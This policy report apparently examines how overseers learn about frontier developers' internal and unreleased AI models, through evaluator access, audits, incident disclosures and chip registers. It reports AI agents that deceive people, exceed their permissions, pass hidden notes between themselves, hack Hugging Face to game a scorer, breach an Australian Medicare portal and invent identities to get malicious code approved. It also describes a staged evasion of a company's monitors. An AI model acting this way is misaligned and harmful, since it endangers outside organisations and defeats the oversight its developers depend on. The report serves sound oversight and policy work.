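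Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons through a problem. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose in its public report. METR designed the process to assess a company at regular intervals, regardless of what the company was releasing, so a review can include a model that is never released.

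In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It tested the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

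METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Some of this evidence came from incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power.

A model's opportunity to go rogue depended on whether the companies would notice. They told METR enough about their models' design for it to conclude that none of the most capable ones could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, so anyone who monitors that text has a good chance of spotting a plot. The METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acted as a rogue model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught this almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's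 notes and brainstorming.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

Public evidence would have supported part of this conclusion, since METR also tested released models and read the companies' published safety documents. But without access from the companies, outsiders could not have learned how the unreleased models were built or how the companies monitored them. METR says this access let it put an upper bound on the danger without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

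#### What the companies could hold back

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented. But each company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the report lost some interesting details this way. A company could also have left the study without public notice at any time before it approved its disclosures.

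METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions. The omissions probably make the companies look somewhat better than a full account would, but METR still published an uncomfortable finding about four of the world's leading developers.

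METR names only the companies that took part. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them, although METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have provided access for other work. Because a company could withdraw without public notice, readers cannot tell whether an absent developer refused, was never invited, or started the process and withdrew. The study therefore gives overseers little information about the developers they might worry about most.

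METR also relied largely on each company to identify its most capable model, though nothing suggests that any company offered a less capable one instead.

### Government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, which covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's successor, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inherited the agreements.

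Such terms suit a model planned for commercial release, and a company could probably withhold an internal-only model without breaking the agreement. In early 2025, the US institute also authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. Developers who used Scale AI's service could choose whether to share their results with governments.

Government testers can still learn things about models that most people cannot use. Britain's AISI ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, took 17 of them, and an OpenAI agent took the other two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm. It published the results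 even though they embarrassed the companies that supply it with models, so an overseer that relies on agreements does not have to keep quiet about what it finds.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer can sometimes read what a company has cut from its public documents. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version omits. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, but METR was still reviewing Anthropic's own account of itself.

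In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to embed outside evaluators too.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The two sides also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

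Anthropic carried out part of its pledge on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

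The exception for architecture could matter because METR's finding that monitors had a good chance of catching a rogue agent rested partly on how the companies had built their models. If a future model could reason at length without writing anything down, that might be both a trade secret and the most important thing an evaluator could tell the public. If the company redacted it, METR could at least say that it disagreed with the redaction.

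METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free use of the models.

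OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Evaluators who depend on candid conversations could learn less if employees believe Balesni's account, whether or not it is accurate.

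Better access also cannot make up for weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the one tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An embedded team depends less on artificial tests, though, because it can watch how staff use a model in their ordinary work.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

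Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered the July 2026 attack on its own systems. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, the public GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The internal model did most of the damage.

OpenAI's staff had seen warnings for weeks, according to the company's technical report of 26 August. On 13 May, six days before METR published its study, agents in training began to exchange notes through a shared store of software packages. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using these notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of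 the store. OpenAI shut down that version of the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood what the agents' communication meant.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

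On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert about agents inside its network. While investigating it the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. The FBI already knew about the attack by the time OpenAI noticed, according to people familiar with the case cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

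Hugging Face had the address, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, but it could hardly have worked out what kind of model was responsible. OpenAI first described it as a "pre-release model", which suggested a coming product. A week later, OpenAI (2026) corrected this, saying the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. According to CyberScoop, only a small number of employees had used it. The public learned that the model existed because it broke into another company, but needed OpenAI's explanation to know what it was.

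#### What METR could check afterwards

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate after the attack became public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added a larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simpler search. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

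The extra access improved the findings. Until their third visit, the investigators thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's records alone would probably not have shown this, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning.

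OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR had used more than 100 in its private report. The investigators could not query the internal model, but OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

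METR had earlier argued that an independent investigation should also look for the cause in the model's training and check whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On both points the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI admitted in its report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, but METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. The report also omits the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The seven questions METR had agreed to answer included one about the agents' instructions.

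METR worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. This is a drawback of cooperation, since an overseer that could demand access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### How Australia learned about Medicare

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the break-in.

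OpenAI didn't notice either until it reviewed its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing an address the public can use to report security flaws. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

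The Australian government then added its own delays. Services Australia's security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's chief information security officer planned to ask the company to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach later that month.

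OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

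The case supports both sides of the argument about cooperation. OpenAI volunteered a damaging fact that the overseer had little chance of finding. But it also chose when to disclose it, and a stricter deadline could have brought the disclosure forward by about a month. No deadline for reporting known incidents would have helped between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know about the breach. Even a subpoena in early July for every breach of a government website would not have uncovered this one unless someone had gone through the raw records.

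That kind of search is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with its own models. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits to analyse its much smaller set of transcripts. An overseer who compelled a developer to hand over everything would also need the computing power to review it, and might have to rent that power, or the models, from the company under investigation.

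### The channels compared

The table compares what outsiders gained from each channel. Depth is how far they saw into the model and the company's use of it.

| Channel | Depth | Timing | Independence | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company study | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information about their use | Two months after the assessment period | METR wrote the report; companies could remove non-public details | Yes, and it could withdraw silently |
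| US and UK government testing | Tests of the models that developers provide | Usually around release | Government testers | Yes |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, close to an employee's access | Continuing since October | METR can publish without approval, with limited redactions | Yes; Anthropic's pledge is voluntary |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, but no use of the internal model | Six weeks after the attack | OpenAI set the dates and could redact | Yes |
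| Hugging Face's own detection | The attack, but not the model behind it | Within days | Complete | No |
| OpenAI's notice to Australia | One breach, as OpenAI described it | 83 days after the breach | Services Australia checked its own logs | In practice, yes |
| Subpoenas and other legal demands | Potentially deep, but mostly confidential so far | Months | Investigators choose what to ask for | Not without legal risk |

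Hugging Face was faster and more independent than any evaluator, but it detected an internal model only because the model attacked it. It would have learned nothing about a model that misbehaved only inside the company that developed it.

Legal demands have so far done more to secure evidence than to produce findings. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A preservation demand only prevents records from being lost or destroyed. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into several developers is still under way.

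Since August 2026 the European Commission, unlike METR, has been able to fine developers that give incomplete or misleading answers to its information requests. But the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the Commission may learn from a request without publishing anything, and the amount published is a poor measure of what regulators have learned.

In Australia, the best documents came from the government. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. They show when officials learned of the Medicare breach but contain little about the model. Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

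This record is not a fair test of whether cooperation works better. Developers had let evaluators test their models for years before the first of these subpoenas, and no government is known to have forced a developer to open an internal model to inspectors. The companies also differ, since METR's study covers companies willing to take part and the incidents involve a company whose safeguards had failed.

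Cooperation also took place under outside pressure. OpenAI invited METR in after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and found the Medicare breach in the review that followed. Anthropic gave METR its new access while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Both companies might have cooperated without that pressure, but nobody can tell from these cases how much they would have shown. A better comparison may come from Anthropic, where METR is investigating incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. If the Federal Trade Commission examines the same incidents and publishes its findings, outsiders could see what each investigation missed.

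## Which forms of oversight keep displaced work in view?

Overseers can best keep unreleased models in view by placing duties on the whole company and setting fixed dates for its reports. A developer then gains no legal advantage by withholding a release. But the reports depend on the developer's honesty, and auditors can't yet reliably detect deliberate deception. Work abroad is harder to track because overseers need chip records and help from other governments, and neither is well developed.

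### Duties on the company instead of the model

Many gaps in current law come from rules that apply to a particular model at a particular moment. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

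Under one illustrative proposal, a covered company could have to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in models it is "training, storing, or deploying", along with the tests it used. Between those dates, it might also have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. The duty would be the same whether the company called the result a new model, an update or an experiment. Because the duty extends to stored models, it would cover a finished model that nobody uses. The EU AI Act leaves such models out, even on a broad reading.

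Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can base a good legal trigger on the models themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, but it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A trigger based on dangerous properties would be worse. Developers could stay outside the law by not investigating their models, so they would have the same reason to avoid investigating as Arlen's company had to avoid auditing its staff.

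They also compare AI with banking. Supervisors watch the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time.

California and New York already base their heavier duties partly on a company's revenue. A company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, could therefore train very large models without having to send either state a quarterly summary. A test based on research spending would cover such a company once it spent enough.

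The cost of an entity-based law would fall on a few rich companies and would depend on what the law required of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the requirements open, describing possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

A developer could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that so few companies could hardly do this unnoticed. Their reply is less convincing when a subsidiary is abroad. The law could count its spending, but an overseer would need help from the parent company or a foreign government to question its staff. The law would also miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer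 to that.

### Reports on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer would write one whenever it put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, and would have to argue that the model was safe to deploy. The report could generally focus on the company's most capable or riskiest internal model. Regulators would receive the details about insider threats in confidence.

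This would add little work for a developer, since one document would replace three. The duty to report would begin the day staff start using a model, so the developer could not avoid it by cancelling a release. But the developer would decide whether a model was "substantially" more capable than the last one, and that word leaves about as much room for interpretation as "extensively" does in the state laws. The developer also would not have to report a model that nobody had put into use.

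Fixed dates reduce the first problem, because a report comes due even if the developer thinks nothing important has changed. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covered developers would send the federal government confidential disclosures every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research. The disclosures would use measures that an auditor could check. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days, which is the time the Securities and Exchange Commission gives public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

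Suppose that in July, engineers let an internal model launch training runs by itself for the first time. California might learn about it from a summary in the autumn. Under ARI's rule, the government could learn about it within a week, but only if the company accepted that the change was material.

DiMolfetta reported on the framework in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), while Jay Clayton's federal task force was working out how the government should deal with developers. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting and has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations.

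### Reports on how much of the research AI does itself

Outsiders know particularly little about how developers use AI to build more AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence comes almost entirely from companies' "patchy, voluntary releases", and that the first transparency laws do not focus on this use of AI.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose a reporting standard for this work in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which Apollo Research published on 23 November 2026. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, which begins with writing code and could end with agents deciding what to research and which models to deploy. Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts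 a week, and people read about 50 of them.

These figures point to a limit on every kind of disclosure, because even an honest developer can report only what its staff know. If nobody at the company understands what the agents are doing, an overseer who relies on the company won't understand it either.

Pistillo and colleagues would therefore measure how well people still supervise the agents. In one proposed test, the company plants known flaws, such as a code change that opens a back door, among the agents' ordinary work and counts how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. If it plants 100, the software catches 90 and people catch four of the remaining ten, the miss rate is 6%. American airports test their screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray displays. The test would probably understate the miss rate, because reviewers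 and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Another measure is the time between an agent's action and someone dealing with it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a larger incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to finish. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a growing backlog could still warn a government that a company was losing control.

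Companies would also list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model internally. They would report any case where an agent made one of those decisions anyway, and how much computing power agents could use without asking. Testers would check whether the people in charge were using their own judgement by giving them deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they rejected.

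The tests would take up reviewers' time, and the results could help an attacker if they leaked, which is a reason to send them to the government in confidence. Apollo sells monitoring software and assesses developers, so it might gain business from such a standard, although the measures would be useful whoever ran the tests. The measures can only describe declared work, because nobody plants test flaws in a project the overseer doesn't know about.

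### Audits graded by how much deception they allow for

All of these reports need checking. For each of the four assurance levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, the table shows what an auditor needs and what a deceptive company could still hide.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What a deceptive company could still hide | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's own information and access to particular systems | Almost any undeclared work | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
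| AAL-2 | More non-public information, direct evidence and a review of the whole company | An undisclosed training run | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A reliable account of how the company used its computing power | Smaller undisclosed runs | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the findings | Very little | Not yet feasible |

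AAL-2 is the most important step for internal models because it widens the audit from one product to the whole company, including its internal deployments, security and decision-making. That should reveal whether staff use a declared model far more heavily than the company's reports suggest.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators give some idea of how much access a developer will now allow. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. Apollo will study some unreleased models, and METR will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

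OpenAI still controls the scope under these terms. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unflattering. Apollo's team will probably see as much detail about the chosen models as AAL-2 requires, but the agreement gives the team no right to investigate if it suspects an undeclared project.

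#### Accounting for computing power

The two highest levels depend on accounting for a company's computing power, and even a small margin of error could hide a training run. Suppose a developer has a million chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would need about 32,000 of them, or roughly 3%. An auditor who accounted for 95% of the company's computing would have done well by the standards of most accounting exercises, but could still have missed the run.

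Developers have also been reluctant to open these records. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway. Most of the assessment's decisive evidence never became public. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to try out AAL-3 methods with auditors and governments now, so that the methods are ready when needed. They also think an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically once the facts behind them change. Otherwise, an annual audit of a model retrained every week would soon mislead its readers.

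#### Who chooses the auditor?

The fees for a deep audit are small for a frontier developer, so the main drawback is the risk that its secrets will leak. Auditors can reduce that risk by letting only a few members of their team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

An auditor could also fail by going easy on a client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. A developer that expects an awkward audit could look for a more lenient firm. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and a body that could discipline auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress set up under the Sarbanes-Oxley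 Act to supervise the auditors of public companies.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the developer

#### Employees

An employee can tell an overseer that a project exists even when every official document omits it. This information may be just as useful if the project is abroad, and collecting it costs the public very little.

The chance of hearing about a hidden project depends heavily on how many people know of it. If each of *n* people would report it with probability *p*, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one does so is

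1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 3%, a project that 100 people know about has a 95% chance of coming to light. With ten people the chance is 26%, slightly above the 22.5% at which the strict and cooperative overseers saw the same amount in the earlier model of visibility. So even modest protection for whistleblowers could matter. But people don't decide independently whether to report, because one dismissal can frighten a whole office. And if agents do more of the research, companies will need fewer people on each project, so fewer could report it.

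Legal protection also has to cover employees who report dangers that break no law. CNA explains that US law places no general duty on developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in testing. An employee who reveals a worrying internal model may therefore be describing something legal. A statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking would leave that employee exposed, as would one that covers only safety staff if the employee works in another role.

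In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win supermajorities in the Congress elected in November 2026, enough to override a presidential veto. He argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections from staff have achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because developers fear losing people they need. Employees therefore have some influence even without a new law. Pressure from staff works best at companies whose employees care about safety, which may not be the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

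#### Registers of chips and data centres

Few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a government could ask them to record every large sale. Owners would report where they installed the chips and whether they sold them on, and data centres would report their size and electricity use. An overseer could use these records to find where anyone had enough hardware for a frontier training run. The 32,000 chips in the example above would be easy to overlook at a company that owns a million, but they would stand out in a new building in a country with no frontier developer.

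A register is therefore most useful for detecting relocation. It reveals much less about internal deployment, because the same chips can both train a secret model and run a public chatbot. It also becomes less informative as developers learn to build strong models with less computation, as OpenAI did with o1-mini.

Governments have only parts of such a register, including exporters' records under the US rule of November 2026 and the disclosures that Malaysia plans to require. Records of the first sale can also go out of date when chips change hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations are unproven, but they show why a register would need someone to visit data centres and count the chips. According to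 the same roundup, members of Congress want stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

The paperwork would cost little compared with the hardware. The commercial and political drawbacks are more serious, since anyone who read the register would learn how much computing power each company had and where an attacker might find it.

#### Checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who pays for its computing power, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A customer-check rule would require the provider to find out who ultimately owns the customer, much as a bank does before opening an account, and to tell the government about unusually large jobs. An overseer could then learn of a training run in Singapore from the data centre's operator, even if the developer didn't disclose it.

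A cloud provider would not necessarily know what a customer was training, and many customers would object if it tried to find out. A weak identity check could also miss the real owner behind an intermediary. Some of the largest developers would face no independent check. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so a rule that relied on cloud providers would have Google reporting on itself. Strict rules in one country could send customers to providers elsewhere, unless the countries with most of the advanced chips adopted similar rules.

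#### Verification between governments

Inspecting work abroad ultimately requires agreements between governments. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined their case the following month and recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify what developers are doing.

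Researchers have suggested that chips could occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would use them to repeat small parts of the run and check whether the fingerprints matched. This would let inspectors confirm how the developer trained the model without watching the whole run. They would still need to know where all the relevant chips were, because they would get no fingerprints from undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors had much the same problem in Iraq, which had not declared some of its buildings.

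This technology isn't ready for governments to rely on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up its development so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later. They also want any intervention to avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage. An agreement that only one side could verify would create that disadvantage, because the honest side would hold back while the other carried on in secret.

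Verification would be expensive, and governments would have to let foreigners near some of their most valuable facilities. A government could also refuse to sign an agreement, or withdraw from it if relations worsened. But a limited agreement to exchange chip records would help national overseers well before anyone could verify the details of a training run.

### Start with cooperation and escalate

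An overseer also has to decide what to do with the evidence. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known answer in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator handles most cases at the base, through persuasion. A company that doesn't respond receives a warning, then a civil penalty, then perhaps a criminal prosecution, and at the top it can lose its licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. Persuasion works better when the regulator has severe sanctions in reserve, because the company knows what refusal can lead to.

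Ayres and Braithwaite worried that a regulator who cooperates with a company for years may grow too close to it. They proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that these groups could object if the regulator was too lenient. For AI, an evaluator that can publish without the developer's approval could partly fill that role.

An AI overseer might begin with regular reports and an audit based largely on trust. If the audit found unexplained computing power, or an employee credibly reported an undeclared model, the overseer could demand staff interviews and a deeper audit. It would impose a large fine for deliberate concealment, and if a developer refused to stop something dangerous, it could order the model shut down. A company that declared a hidden project before anyone found it would receive a smaller fine. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis implies that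 this discount would attract few confessions unless companies that stayed silent faced a real risk of discovery.

This approach gives wary developers less reason to hide than a regime that punishes every bad test result. It also costs less, because the overseer can save its most expensive inspections for companies that have given it reason to investigate. But it depends on the overseer noticing when a company stops cooperating.

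#### How hard should the top sanction be to use?

American lawmakers are still debating the government's strongest enforcement powers over AI. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act.

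Wiblin objects that the power would be almost impossible to use. He says the commerce secretary would have to sign off on the case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order to stop training would expire after 45 days, after which the government would have to prove everything again. If he is right, the threat of using the power would do little to encourage cooperation lower down.

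Anthropic's caution has some merit, though. A developer that fears a sudden, unexplained order has a reason to keep its findings to itself, and Anthropic had received such an order in June. Requiring a judge's approval could reassure honest developers that a candid report wouldn't get them shut down on weak evidence. The 45-day limit is harder to defend on those grounds, since a dangerous model may be just as dangerous after 45 days. Pistillo and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the secretaries of commerce and homeland security use emergency powers.

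#### What if one hidden project is enough?

Under graduated enforcement, a regulator forgives a company's first offence because it expects to be able to punish a second. If one hidden AI project could do irreversible harm, there might be no second offence to punish. Escalation is also slow in practice. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

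Defenders of graduated enforcement can reply that only the penalties need to start low. From the first day, an overseer can require every developer to account for its computing power, protect whistleblowers and accept surprise checks, without accusing anyone. It can also skip the lower penalties in an emergency. Starting with harsh penalties wouldn't help the overseer find a hidden project.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants harsher penalties for declared problems. It is less satisfying if the harm could happen within hours, because an overseer who arrives afterwards would be too late. The law would then have to impose precautions before the work begins, such as requiring a person to authorise every large training run and limiting what an internal model may do by itself. Those precautions would stop a careless developer more reliably than a deceptive one. A developer determined to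 run one secret project could ignore them, and Brundage and colleagues consider the audits that might expose the project infeasible. How much that matters depends on how likely it is that a company could do such harm alone and in secret, which nobody has measured.

### Designs against routes

The table shows how each design applies to the three routes. The column on models never released mainly shows whether a design covers a model that nobody uses.

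| Design | Work moved abroad | Internal deployment | Models never released | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
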